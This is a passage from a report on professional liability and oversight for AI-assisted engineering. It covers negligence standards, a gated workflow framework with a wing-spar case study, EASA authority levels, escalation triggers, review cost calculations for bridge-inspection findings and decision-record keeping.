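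A client can also lose a claim because of an expert's carelessness. In August 2026 a federal court in Tacoma excluded an expert whose report cited invented academic articles, then dismissed the claim for lack of evidence, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026). The expert's field isn't stated, so the case may not involve engineering, but federal courts apply the same evidence rule to engineers.

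### How a court would judge reliance on a tool

Even without a decided engineering case, the law gives a fairly clear idea of what a court would ask. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on unintended harm from AI. The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers only English private law. It doesn't bind judges, although they have adopted some of the taskforce's earlier statements, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*.

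The statement treats AI as a tool. Professionals must use it with reasonable skill and care, as in the rest of their work. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* includes architects among these professionals, and the same reasoning should apply to engineers.

Suppose an AI tool drafts the calculations for a footbridge and leaves out the weight of a crowd. An engineer approves them, and the bridge fails. An English court would ask:

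1. whether the engineer owed a duty of care to the person who suffered the loss;
2. what a reasonably competent engineer in that field would have done with the tool;
3. whether doing that would have prevented the loss;
4. whether the loss was a foreseeable result.

Most of the argument would be about what a competent engineer would have done. Other engineers would give expert evidence about normal practice, and the court would consult any guidance from professional bodies. If competent engineers add up the loads before accepting such calculations and this engineer didn't, the engineer was probably negligent. If none of the checks a competent engineer makes would have caught the tool's error, the engineer wasn't negligent, even though the bridge was unsafe.

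The claimant can also challenge how the engineer chose the tool. DAC Beachcroft expects claimants to allege that professionals picked an unsuitable model, didn't investigate or test it, or didn't validate its output. A project engineer who had to use whatever the engineering firm bought may have a good defence to the complaint about choice, but the firm would then have to answer it.

Under the Bolam test, English courts usually accept a professional's conduct if a responsible body of peers would have acted the same way. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) confirms that the test still applies to clinicians who use AI. Bolitho, decided after Bolam, added that the peers' view must withstand logical examination. Following professional guidance therefore helps but is not a complete defence, as Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* points out. If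 many firms stopped checking loads by hand because their software was usually right, a judge could still find that practice unreasonable.

American courts also compare engineers with their peers. Clark Hill's *Navigating the AI Revolution* explains that engineers don't have to use the best available technology unless a law or contract sets a higher standard. Manufacturers can face a stricter test based on what was feasible. The Iowa Supreme Court has held that a whole industry's inaction doesn't excuse the failure to adopt a feasible safety advance. If a court treated design software as a product, it could find the vendor at fault for omitting a warning that all its competitors also omitted, yet find that the engineer who used the software had met the standard of care.

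These tests would probably give different results for the early and late mistakes at Hartford. The designers might have argued that other engineers in the early 1970s would have simplified such a large frame in the same way. Competent engineers seem much less likely to testify that they would have ignored a roof that sagged twice as far as predicted.

### Whether a prudent engineer should have used AI

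The statement also supports the opposite claim, that a professional was negligent for not using AI. Its examples, none from engineering, are a radiologist who doesn't use a very effective system for finding tumours, an auditor who doesn't use AI to look for fraud in a huge number of transactions, and a solicitor who doesn't advise a client to consider AI for reviewing documents. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, the question is whether a reasonable professional of comparable rank or specialism should have used AI in that context.

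For now, this claim would be hard to win against a structural engineer, because the claimant would need evidence that competent engineers already used a reliable AI checker for that kind of work. Recent models classified risk poorly in the hazard analysis tests, which would help the defence. A claim about ultrasound data from a reactor lid might be stronger in a few years, if using models to screen that data becomes normal practice.

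The claimant must also prove that the tool would have made a difference. Minnesota Lawyer's *Experts foresee legal malpractice risk for those who eschew AI* (2026) quotes an expert who calls this "an uphill battle" in claims against lawyers, because someone would have to show what a particular tool would have produced from a particular prompt at the time. Engineers' clients would face the same problem.

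Suppose an AI checker finds 60% of missing loads, and engineers act on 80% of its warnings. The chance that it would have prevented an error of this kind is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. Civil courts ordinarily require proof that something is more likely than not, so a claim that depends on the checker preventing the error would narrowly fail if this were the only evidence. A claimant could get stronger evidence by running the original drawings through the version of the tool available at the time. This is practical with a frozen model, but often impossible if the vendor hosted the model and has since replaced it.

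### What the outcomes mean for the four positions

The discipline cases favour the traditional view that the engineer who approves the work is accountable for it. Kovacik couldn't escape responsibility for what he sealed by pointing to the people who had advised him, and a board is unlikely to be more forgiving if the adviser is software. But the Hartford designers dismissed warnings for years, which counts against the view's prediction that the threat of discipline will make engineers careful.

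Under English law, an injured person often has a claim against the firm. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrongful use of AI and can't pass certain duties to the developer, according to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*. These rules determine who pays compensation, but not who inside the firm must explain the design.

These outcomes give the least support to assigning the vendor a share of accountability. Neither investigation put the main blame on the program's maker, and Legal IT Insider reports the taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. A company that sells a tool specifically for sizing beams could still face claims, because it can easily foresee that someone will build the beams.

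None of the cases properly tests the claim that people can't be accountable for decisions they don't control, because the Hartford designers had years to investigate, a hand calculation could have exposed the error at Sleipner, and Kovacik could have declined to seal the report. An engineer with ten minutes to review 300 steel members would have a better excuse, and California's AB 316 would still let that engineer blame the manager or the vendor.

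A few cases also can't show how often the stated owner of a decision is the one held accountable. Hartford and Sleipner A are famous because the failures were spectacular, and smaller failures may have ended differently. Settlements are even weaker evidence, because companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial, and often keep the terms private. If 50 firms had privately settled claims over AI-informed designs this year, the public record might look the same.

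## Which recommendations must go to a named human

At Hartford, reports that the roof was sagging kept going back to the engineers whose prediction they contradicted. An escalation rule would have sent those reports to someone else. Firms that use AI tools also need an escalation rule, because without one a busy engineer decides case by case which recommendations deserve a second look.

A firm could send every AI recommendation to an engineer, or only those where a mistake would do serious harm. It could also split the work into small tasks and decide for each one how AI may take part and what must happen before anyone relies on the result.

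If engineers review every recommendation, nobody has to predict which ones are wrong. But this is expensive, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) points out that review doesn't by itself record what the reviewer checked or against which specification. Some checks may also be better done by a program, which can confirm the positions of 200 bolt holes more reliably than an engineer can by eye.

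Deciding what to review by how serious a mistake would be puts engineers' time where mistakes would do the most harm, and Engineers Europe follows this idea in advising stricter checks for riskier uses. However, the severity of a mistake doesn't show how likely the tool is to make it, or whether a reviewer would notice. An error in the drawing of a bridge girder could be as dangerous as choosing a bad repair for the girder, but a program can check the drawing's dimensions, while judging the repair takes an engineer.

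### Deciding unit by unit

Tan, who works at Queen's University Belfast, has developed the third approach into a formal framework. It divides a job into "workflow units", each small enough for one arrangement to suit all of it. For each unit, the firm works through these questions until one settles the matter:

1. Does an established conventional tool already do the work, so that AI would add nothing worthwhile? If so, the firm keeps the tool and leaves AI out.
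2. Can AI contribute, and is the firm allowed to use it? If not, people normally do the work without AI.
3. May something the AI produces become the finished work? If not, AI only advises and an authorised person decides.
4. Has the firm approved precise criteria, and does it have a reliable program that checks them the same way every time? If so, the AI's work must pass that program, which Tan calls a deterministic gate.
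5. If only the criteria exist, has the firm used a sample of similar cases to set a score above which the AI's work rarely breaks them? If so, work above that score gets through this statistical gate.
6. If neither gate is available, an authorised person adjudicates, which means accepting, revising or rejecting the AI's draft.

A named person is therefore the default whenever AI may produce the work but nobody has built a trustworthy check for it. Someone must also approve the gates' criteria. A gate for a handrail might check its height and strength but not whether a child could climb it. No program can confirm that the criteria cover everything meant by a requirement written in ordinary language, so Tan leaves that judgement to an authorised person.

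The third and sixth questions lead to two different jobs for the engineer. For example, if an inspector photographs a crack in a bridge, an engineer who decides with AI advice may read the tool's notes, labelled as advice, but writes the assessment personally. An engineer who adjudicates receives a finished assessment from the tool and decides whether to release it. The signature looks the same in both cases, but the adjudicator starts from the AI's draft, which was the worst-performing arrangement in Siddique's model of hazard analysis. A firm can require an engineer who decides with AI advice to reach a view before reading that advice.

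For both jobs, the firm must record who had the authority, what they did and why, and which material came from AI. Until a unit has an authorised person in place, the firm may not use AI for it and continues with its existing process. Tan promises only that an authorised person made the decision, because "Human authority does not imply human correctness".

The firm also declares a fallback in advance for when a gate or an adjudicator rejects the AI's work. The fallback might be to ask the AI to try again, give the work to an engineer, or stop. Without one, a project team facing a deadline might be tempted to loosen the criteria until the draft passes. A fallback doesn't guarantee a good result, though, so the firm needs separate evidence that it works.

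For work that recurs, Tan shows when a gate makes the results better than they were before AI. If people handle the rejected cases as well as they used to, then

improvement ≥ *P* × (*q* − *e* − *g*)

Here *P* is the share of cases in which the gate admits the AI's work. Among those cases, *q* is how often people would have made a mistake without AI, *e* is how often the AI's work breaks the written criteria, and *g* is how often it meets the criteria but fails the real requirement. If the gate admits 70% of cases and *q*, *e* and *g* are 3%, 0.5% and 1%, the share of correct results rises by at least 0.7 × 1.5, or about one percentage point. If poorly written criteria raised *g* to 3%, the formula would no longer guarantee any improvement. A firm must also measure *q* on the admitted cases, since a gate may admit mostly easy ones that people rarely got wrong.

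### The wing-spar case

Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of part of a wing spar, the main beam inside a wing. The segment was tapered aluminium, 2.4 metres long, fixed at one end and loaded at the other. Tan divided the job into 17 units and set the criteria, tools and fallbacks before starting. One unit used a deterministic gate and six kept conventional tools. A person made the decision with AI advice in six others and adjudicated AI-produced material in the remaining four. None used a statistical gate, because a one-off study has no stream of similar cases.

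The gate applied to the spar's geometry. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, wrote a computer-aided design (CAD) program to draw the spar, without access to the checking program or the reference design. The gate ran the CAD program, reopened the file it produced and made 23 checks, including checks of the units, the number of faces and the positions of the holes. Tan had tested the gate on 32 cases, including copies of a correct design with deliberate faults, such as a hole moved by one millimetre or a missing stiffener. The gate rejected every faulty copy.

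The AI's first CAD program passed all 23 checks. If it had failed, the AI would have had two more attempts. If those had failed too, an engineer would have written the program and run it through the same checks, and the work would have stopped if that version also failed. Tan judged whether the geometry suited the analysis, which the checks did not cover.

Finite element analysis divides a structure into a mesh of small pieces, and the result has converged when making the pieces smaller no longer changes it. Tan required the stress to change by no more than 5% between the medium and fine meshes. In the flange, the flat outer part of the spar, it rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals, a change of 25.9% relative to the finer result.

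The evaluation program returned "not converged" for all four stress criteria, so under Tan's rule they went to engineering judgement. This outcome meant that the evidence was insufficient to show whether the spar was safe or unsafe. An engineer in a hurry might have passed the flange because it seemed to be using only about half of the metal's yield strength of 469 megapascals. The buckling results passed because they had converged and the lowest was more than three times the required value.

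The stress rule also had a gap. Tan had expected a misleading peak at the fixed end and excluded that area, but the highest remaining stress appeared at the loaded tip. A later calculation showed that stress in the middle of the flange had changed by only about 0.2%, which suggests that the problem was confined to the ends. Tan still left the verdicts unchanged, because any better rule would have to be set before a new run. This discipline is useful for firms because it stops them from rewriting a criterion once they know which version the design would pass.

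The case shows that an engineer can carry out the framework, but not that it makes engineering safer. Tan designed the framework, ran the study, approved the criteria and received the unresolved results, so the case didn't test escalation to an independent person. The AI succeeded at the first attempt, so the fallback wasn't tested, and the result is little evidence of how often the AI would succeed. The study didn't compare the method with ordinary working, so nobody knows whether it saves time. Two engineers might also divide the same job differently. Even if every unit follows its rules, the finished structure may not be safe, because a correct check can still use wrong figures from an earlier unit.

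### Levels of authority in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much authority it has. In June 2026 it released the latest version of its scheme, Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, and took comments until August 12 (EASA, 2026). It also described the four levels in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September (EASA, 2026).

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
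|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Does not interact with it directly |
| 1 | Helps with information, analysis or a decision | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Makes some decisions or acts automatically | Oversees it and can override it at any time |
| 3 | Makes and carries out decisions with full authority | Steps in from a distance when necessary, or is absent |

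EASA's final guidance of March 2024 kept the human user accountable at Level 2 but said accountability at Level 3 would need specific thought. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the new proposal, EASA would let an independent system imitate a human overseer in some Level 3 uses to meet the EU AI Act's oversight requirement. An engineering firm that copied this arrangement would still need a person to receive the decisions that neither system could settle.

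The concept paper isn't binding. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for AI in aviation, which classify systems by authority and then by safety impact.

EASA's levels describe who has authority, while Tan's framework describes what must happen before a firm relies on a piece of work. Tan doesn't claim that the two correspond. Most design-office tools would probably count as Level 1, because an engineer makes the decision. But Level 1 seems to cover both an engineer who writes an assessment with AI advice and one who approves the AI's finished assessment. It also fits screening tools such as the Ringhals model poorly, because nobody separately decides on the data these tools don't flag.

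Under EASA's position on tools used by approved organisations, a tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. A firm that reads only what its tool flags would then have to prove how well the tool catches the items that need review.

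### What should trigger an escalation

Some recommendations should go to a named person, whatever arrangement the firm has chosen for that kind of work. A firm could assign the five usual triggers as follows.

| Trigger | Who receives the decision | Who may stop work |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake would be severe or irreversible | A senior engineer in that field who did not use the tool | The approving engineer or the senior engineer |
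| The input is outside the tool's tested range | The approving engineer, who does the work without the tool | The engineer using the tool |
| The result conflicts with an independent check | A second engineer who produced neither answer | The checker |
| Nobody can explain the result | The head of that engineering discipline | The approving engineer |
| The model version has changed | The head of discipline, who decides how to retest it | The head of discipline, in every office |

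A small consultancy would have to combine some of these roles or pay an outside engineer to take them. In any firm, one person should be enough to stop work, but only the person who received the decision should be able to restart it. If a project manager could restart it, they would decide based on the deadline.

For irreversible decisions, timing matters as much as seniority. An engineer can correct a foundation drawing cheaply until the contractor pours the concrete, so the decision has to reach the senior engineer before then.

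An input outside the tested range can be hard to detect. In its 2024 guidance, EASA expects developers to monitor for such inputs but notes that this is much harder for images and text than for simple tables of data. A tool trained only on concrete bridges may give an ordinary-looking answer about a timber one. The person entering the data therefore needs a written description of the tested range, and if the vendor hasn't supplied one, the firm has to determine the range by testing.

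When a result conflicts with an independent check, the second engineer should look for the cause of the difference rather than average the two figures or ask another AI model to settle the matter. At Sleipner, averaging the computer's figure with a correct hand calculation would still have left the wall too weak. A second model's agreement with the first would be weak evidence because both may make the same mistake; Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors.

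A result is unexplained if nobody can give an engineering reason for it. The engineer doesn't need to know how the model works. If a tool recommends no repair for a wide crack, "the crack is old, stable and in a part that carries no load" is a reason someone can check on site. If the only reason is that the tool gave the crack a low score, the recommendation should go to the head of discipline.

How much a new model version matters depends on how the firm checks the model's work. With a deterministic gate, the firm can continue, because the gate's checks don't depend on what produced the work. Tan requires new calibration for a statistical gate after any material change to the model. When a person reviews the output, a change can be harder to notice, because the reviewer may keep looking for the old version's mistakes.

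### A worked example: 400 bridge findings a year

Suppose a consultancy uses an AI tool to screen 400 bridge-inspection findings a year, such as cracks and patches of rust. The tool recommends either repair or no action, and an engineer can review a recommendation for $600. If the tool wrongly dismisses a real defect, the owner eventually pays $120,000 for larger repairs. Assuming for now that the engineer catches every error, review pays when

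chance of error × $120,000 > $600

which means when the chance of error exceeds 0.5%.

The firm doesn't know the tool's error rate, so it reviews every recommendation at first and counts the errors. If *n* independent cases contain no errors, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because a tool with error rate *p* has a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of making no errors in *n* cases, which falls to about 5% when *n* reaches 3/*p*. Tan's more exact figures are 299 error-free cases to show a rate below 1% and 2,995 to show a rate below 0.1%.

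To show that the error rate is below 0.5%, the firm needs 3/0.005, or 600, error-free cases. At 400 cases a year, that takes 18 months and costs $360,000 in reviews. A tool with a true error rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the limit, would have only a 55% chance of completing 600 cases without an error. After one error, the firm would need about 950 cases in total to reach the same conclusion.

The rule of three also assumes that the tool and the kind of case stay the same. If the vendor replaces the model every year, the count restarts after 400 cases and never reaches 600. And 600 correct answers about cracks in concrete decks would be little evidence that the tool is reliable on corrosion in steel hangers.

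Suppose a missed defect in a main girder would cost $3 million. Review then pays when the chance of error exceeds 0.02%, and the firm would need 15,000 error-free cases to show that the tool's error rate is below that. At 400 cases a year, this would take 37.5 years and cost $9 million. The tool may well be good enough, but the firm has no practical way to prove it, so findings about main girders always go to an engineer.

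If 40 of the 400 findings each year concern main girders, the three rules compare as follows.

| Rule | What engineers review | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything | All 400 findings | $240,000 |
| Review by consequence | The 40 girder findings | $24,000 |
| Decide unit by unit | All 400 until the tool passes its test on the other findings, then the 40 girder findings and a random tenth of the rest | $240,000, then $45,600 |

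Reviewing by consequence is cheapest, but it relies on an untested tool for the other 360 findings each year. If the tool wrongly dismissed 2% of them, the owner would lose about $864,000 a year. Deciding unit by unit costs more at first because the firm pays to test the tool. At 360 ordinary findings a year, the test would take at least 20 months. Random checks afterwards give the firm some chance of noticing if the tool gets worse.

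### If reviewers catch only 60% of errors

If reviewers catch only 60% of the tool's errors, each review prevents less harm, so the threshold for an ordinary finding rises from 0.5% to 600/(0.6 × 120,000), or about 0.83%. For a girder, it rises from 0.02% to about 0.033%.

If the tool's error rate is 0.7%, an unreviewed ordinary finding carries an expected loss of $840. A review that caught every error would be worth its $600 cost, but one that caught 60% of errors would prevent only $504 of that loss. The firm would then save money by dropping the review, even though the tool is no safer. It may be better to improve the review or stop using the tool for that work.

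Weak reviewers also weaken the evidence about the tool, because they count some cases with errors as error-free. If they catch 60% of errors and find none in 600 cases, the firm can conclude only that the true error rate is below 3/(0.6 × 600), or about 0.83%. That equals the new threshold, so the two effects cancel and the firm still needs 600 cases. It would need only 360 if a more thorough method, such as a hands-on inspection by another team, established the true condition of each bridge.

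For the girders, the firm would still need 15,000 cases, or 9,000 with perfect inspections, so an engineer must continue to review them. A second reviewer may also be worthwhile. If the second reviewer works independently and also catches 60% of errors, the two together catch 84%. At $3 million per missed defect, the second review saves more than it costs when the tool's error rate exceeds about 0.08%, or one in 1,200. At $120,000 per missed defect, the rate would have to exceed about 2%.

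### Whether escalation produces rubber-stamping

The main objection to escalation is that engineers who receive too many cases will approve them without checking them properly. In software, *What Should I Do?* (Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing earlier research, that reviewers of AI-written code face more code than they can absorb, from contributors who may not fully understand it. Unlike software reviewers, licensed engineers may have to seal the result, but their licence doesn't give them more time to review it.

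In the bridge example, if an engineer costs $150 an hour, each $600 review takes four hours. Reviewing 400 findings would then take 1,600 hours, most of one person's working year. If the firm provides only 400 hours, the engineer can spend an hour on every finding or four hours on each of 100.

Supporters of escalation reply that firms should escalate fewer cases and choose them better. Suppose a four-hour review catches 60% of errors and a one-hour review 20%, and the 400 findings contain four errors. If the triggers pick out 100 findings that include three of the errors, the longer reviews will catch 1.8 of them on average, while quick reviews of everything would catch 0.8. But if the triggers are no better than chance, those 100 findings will contain one error on average, and the longer reviews will catch 0.6. Escalating fewer cases therefore helps only if the triggers identify the cases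 where the tool tends to be wrong. A firm can test this by reviewing a random sample of the rest.

The developers Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed also favoured being selective. They described giving AI work whose results they could verify while keeping judgement and accountability for themselves. The survey covered 860 people at Microsoft in 2025 and another 258 at Microsoft, GitHub and the drug company Pfizer in 2026. The respondents were volunteers describing their own practice, so the study doesn't show that selective review catches more errors.

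Selective review has its own danger, which Tan calls review narrowing. If a firm gives the engineer a list of only those things the automatic checks don't cover, anything missing from both lists goes unchecked. In the handrail example, the program checks height and strength. If the firm asks the engineer to judge only appearance, nobody considers whether a child could climb the handrail. Someone must compare the two lists with the original requirement before the work starts.

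A firm can also watch for rubber-stamping. If an engineer approves 200 escalated recommendations in a row, either the triggers are too broad or the engineer has stopped checking them, and planting a few errors would help the firm tell which. EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. For the bridge consultancy, abnormal operations might mean receiving 100 findings at once after a flood. The engineer who receives them needs the authority to leave recommendations unapproved, and to keep bridges closed if necessary, until the firm finds more reviewers.

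## How ownership is recorded among vendor, engineer and manager

An escalation rule sends a recommendation to a named person, but the name may be wrong within weeks because engineers move to other projects, managers reverse decisions, and vendors replace models. A firm therefore has to keep its record of who owns each decision up to date. It first has to separate several decisions that people often lump together.

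One person may have bought an AI tool, another set it up and a third relied on it, so asking who is responsible for the tool gets no useful answer. The table below shows how a firm could give each stage one owner, assuming it has a director accountable for buying the tool and allowing time for checking, a head of each engineering discipline, and an approving engineer on each project.

| Stage | Who decides | Whom they must consult | Who can veto |
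|---|---|---|---|
| Tool approval | The director | The head of discipline, the vendor and the firm's insurer | The head of discipline |
| Configuration | The head of discipline | The vendor and the engineers who will use the tool | Any approving engineer, for their own project |
| Use on a project | The approving engineer | The engineer running the tool, and the client if the contract restricts AI | The head of discipline |
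| Check | The checker | The engineer who ran the tool, on questions of fact | Nobody |
| Sign-off | The approving engineer | The checker | The checker, until a second engineer settles the disagreement |
| Model update | The head of discipline | The vendor and every approving engineer with open work | Any approving engineer, for their own project |
| Incident | A director who did not approve the tool | The approving engineer, the vendor, the client and the insurer | The head of discipline, over restarting the tool |

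The checker's veto allows them to hold a drawing but not redesign it. If an escalation rule sends a decision to someone else, that person owns it once they accept it. A director with no stake in the tool reviews the incident, because the Hartford designers showed the risk of letting people judge their own work. A small firm would have to pay an outside engineer to do this review.

Configuration is easy to overlook when recording ownership. The bridge-repair system in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models for Understanding Current Damage and Scoring Priority* gives each finding one of five priority levels, using weights stored in a settings file for the type of member and the damage's severity, location and extent. Someone who lowered the weight for location could lower the priority of findings at every bridge without having looked at any of the bridges.

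### Why two names are worse than one

Many firms use a responsibility chart, which lists who does each task, who is accountable for it, and whom to consult or inform. Problems arise when two people are accountable for the same decision. In a hypothetical case, an engineer working alone spends four hours on a review and catches 60% of errors. If the firm adds a second accountable engineer, each spends one hour, trusting the other to be thorough, and catches 20%. Together they catch 1 − 0.8², or 36%, even if their checks are independent. The organisations that approved the Nimrod relied on one another's signatures in much this way.

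The two may also disagree. If one wants to repair a girder and the other doesn't, the chart doesn't show whose decision stands, and the project manager may end up choosing. Two names on one drawing are fine if each person is responsible for a different part of it, which is why North Carolina requires a note under the seal saying which part is whose.

If a committee approves a tool for retaining walls, its minutes may show that five members agreed, but a regulator who asks why they thought it safe in soft clay could get five different answers, or learn that the only member who knew has left. One person has to make the decision, but a committee can still advise, which makes it harder for a director to push through a favourite product.

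Some checks are not assigned to anyone. Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026), a guide for architects, describes a hypothetical sealed code study that cites a fire-resistance provision missing from the adopted building code. A language model had merged the code with another jurisdiction's amendment. The architect read the conclusion but not the provision, and the practice had not assigned anyone to trace the citation. A general policy that staff must review AI output would not have fixed this.

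To keep the recorded owners' names accurate, a firm can let an owner give up a decision only when another qualified person accepts it in writing. The entry should give the date, the open questions and the evidence handed over. If the owner falls ill and nobody has accepted the decision, the recommendation can't take effect. This will delay some projects, but it prevents work from going ahead without an owner.

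### What engineers have to keep

In its July 2025 guidelines, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors calls for comprehensive records of all data inputs, processing methods, assessments of the AI tool and validation procedures. Under the guidelines, engineers should also keep the tool's outputs and give it only data that a licensee has verified as accurate and complete.

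These are guidelines, but the rule behind them is binding. It requires the engineer to demonstrate responsible charge, according to the September 2024 text reproduced by the legal publisher Justia. In a negligence claim, the injured person ordinarily has to prove carelessness, and as Legal 500 points out, a missing record doesn't prove that no review took place. An engineer who reviewed everything but kept no record might therefore defeat a negligence claim and still fail to satisfy the board.

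PEGNL requires auditable records of the tool's version and source, the role AI played, the validation steps and the references used, but does not list the tool's outputs among them. The supporting evidence is mainly about the data for an in-house model and about the vendor for a commercial language model, including the vendor's published commitments on responsible AI and the limitations it has documented. The engineer must also record any sources the tool retrieves from, which is sensible because one outdated bridge report can make a good model's answer wrong.

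PEGNL also requires disclosure, which the North Carolina guidelines don't mention. Its thresholds are hard to reconcile:

- Members must disclose AI use to clients, regulators or stakeholders where it materially influences a deliverable.
- Every report that involved AI must identify the tools, their sources and the verification steps.
- Clients must hear about AI that influences a project's outcome, timeline or cost.

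If an engineer used a language model only to correct the grammar of a report, the model probably did not materially influence the report, but the engineer would still have to name it under the second requirement. Naming the tool every time is safest.

Participants in the ACEC Research Institute study generally preferred to record engineering judgement rather than every interaction with AI. They thought a firm should be able to explain how AI contributed, how engineers reviewed the output, which assumptions they accepted or rejected, and how they reached the decision.

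| Approach | What it can prove | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, methods and validation (North Carolina) | What the tool received and produced, and how the firm tested it | Storage, protection of client data, and long files that few people will read |
| Version, role and validation (Newfoundland and Labrador) | Which tool contributed to which part, and what checks followed | Research on each vendor, and a new entry for each version |
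| Judgement (ACEC participants) | Why the engineer accepted or rejected the recommendation | The engineer's time on every decision |

A complete log can show that a tool recommended a repair and that an engineer approved it six minutes later, but not why the engineer approved it. Even a well-written reason can't be tested without knowing what the tool produced. Most firms would do best to have software automatically save the tool's version, input and output, and to ask the engineer to write only the reason.

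If writing each reason takes 15 minutes, the bridge consultancy would spend 100 hours a year on its 400 findings. At $150 an hour, that is $15,000, or about 6% of the cost of reviewing them all. The written reasons also have commercial value, because insurers now examine how design firms manage AI and may ask for evidence that the checks took place.

### A decision record for one bridge finding

Legal 500 recommends recording the AI's contribution, the test applied to it, the source, the verifier and the result. The record below covers these and adds the reason for the decision and the evidence that would reopen it. The bridge, people and tool in it are invented.

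| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | No. 217, Mill Road Bridge. A dark line 110 mm long beside a weld on the north main girder. The inspector took the photograph on June 3, 2026, from 4 metres away. |
| Question | Does the girder need repair before the next routine inspection? |
| Decision owner | Ana Reyes, licensed engineer and senior bridge engineer. She accepted the decision from the approving engineer, Paul Singh, on June 4. |
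| Tool | Crack-screening model, version 4.2, settings file 11. The firm has tested it on photographs from up to 3 metres. |
| Recommendation | Repair. |
| Reason for escalation | Main girder, and a photograph from outside the tested distance. |
| Owner's view before reading the recommendation | The photograph can't settle whether this is a crack. |
| Independent check | Tom Bell, inspector, June 9. He had not seen the recommendation. He removed 200 mm of paint and ran a magnetic-particle test, in which iron powder gathers along surface cracks. He found none. Photographs and test sheet attached. |
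| Decision and reason | Rejected. The line was dirt along an overlap in the paint, and the bare steel beneath it showed no crack. |
| Remaining doubt | The test would not reveal a crack deep inside the steel. |
| What would reopen it | Rust or a new line near the weld, a crack at the matching weld on the south girder, a fault in the test equipment, or heavier traffic than the current limit allows. |
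| Who receives that evidence | The head of bridge engineering. |
| Signed | Ana Reyes, June 10, 2026. |

If the girder later cracked, Reyes would find this decision harder to defend than a needless repair, so the reason she records describes the steel. An investigator would learn nothing about this girder from "The tool often gets this wrong," even if it is true.

The details about the photograph matter because they affect how well such tools work. In *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026) tested a crack detector on 239 photographs of cracks of known length. The detector found more cracks as the resolution improved, and its most common false alarm was a dark line. They concluded that it performs at least comparably to ordinary visual inspection when a suitable camera is up to 3 metres away. At 3 metres, each pixel covers 0.375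 mm of steel, and at 4 metres, each pixel of the same camera would cover 0.5 mm.

The detector also resized every photograph to 1,500 pixels on its longest side, although some originals had 4,608. An engineer who opens the original may see detail that the model never received, so a firm should keep the original and record how the tool processed it.

The next person to inspect the girder may know nothing about this decision. American standards require a routine inspection of public highway bridges longer than 20 feet at least every two years, according to *BridgeEQA* (2025), and that inspector can look for the evidence listed as grounds for reopening the decision. A new model version isn't on the list, because the decision rests on a physical test. If Reyes had accepted a recommendation of no action on the tool's evidence alone, the list would have to include a vendor's notice of a fault.

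### When a manager overrules the engineer

Suppose Reyes finds a real crack in another girder and decides to close a lane, but a manager keeps the lane open to avoid a penalty for delays. In North Carolina, she would have a duty to warn the regulator and those affected, because the public is in danger. The rule applies to engineering firms as well as individuals, so the firm can't treat her warning as a private matter of conscience.

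Ontario's duty to warn an employer applies sooner but to fewer people. Under Professional Engineers Ontario's *Professional Misconduct*, which sets out a provincial regulation, an engineer who is responsible for the technical adequacy of work and is overruled by a non-technical authority must clearly tell the employer what consequences to expect. Failing to do so is misconduct, even if nobody is in danger. A separate provision requires an engineer who believes the public may be in danger to correct or report the situation.

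Both rules require the engineer to speak up, but the manager's decision can still stand. Florida goes further for government bodies. Florida Administrative Code's *Standards for Supervision of Governmental Employees by Professional Engineers* (2022) prohibits non-professional employees from overriding or modifying an engineer's documents unless a professional engineer in responsible charge of the documents agrees and takes full responsibility.

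A private firm could adopt the same rule. Reyes's record would end with her decision to close the lane. The manager would have to open a new record, give a reason, and find a licensed engineer willing to own the decision. That engineer should see Reyes's refusal and her evidence first. After Ryan Stewart refused to certify crane supports in British Columbia, another engineer sealed a report on them. A shared record would make it harder for an owner to keep asking engineers until one agrees to seal the work.

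### When the vendor updates the model

If the vendor replaces the model after the consultancy has screened 250 of the year's 400 findings, the head of discipline can keep the old version if the vendor still offers it, test the new one, or finish the year without the tool. Keeping the old version is convenient, but Tan points out that a fixed version and configuration make results repeatable without validating them, so the tool can still make the same mistake every time.

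The firm could test the new version on 100 past findings whose true condition inspectors have established. Even if it got all 100 right, the firm would know only that the error rate is probably below 3%, so engineers would have to go back to reviewing every finding for a while. If the new version corrects a fault, the firm also needs to review earlier decisions based on findings that only the tool had examined.

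Some vendors do not announce updates, and a firm may lack the bargaining power to require notice in its licence. The firm can still detect many changes by submitting the same 20 photographs every Monday and comparing the answers. If the tool's answers normally vary, the firm first needs to measure how much they vary.

Ji's *AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026) shows why recording the AI's version number isn't enough. The paper is about model-based systems engineering, in which engineers keep requirements in a structured digital model instead of separate documents. One sample requirement was that a vehicle stop from 100 km/h within 10 metres on a poor road. A language model correctly pointed out that this needs about 3.9 times the acceleration of gravity, more than tyres can provide. But it relied on its training, because the digital model didn't include how the 10 metres was derived. Ji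 warns that another version or prompt could produce a different answer, and the engineers would have no recorded basis for choosing between them.

### When a subconsultant does not disclose AI use

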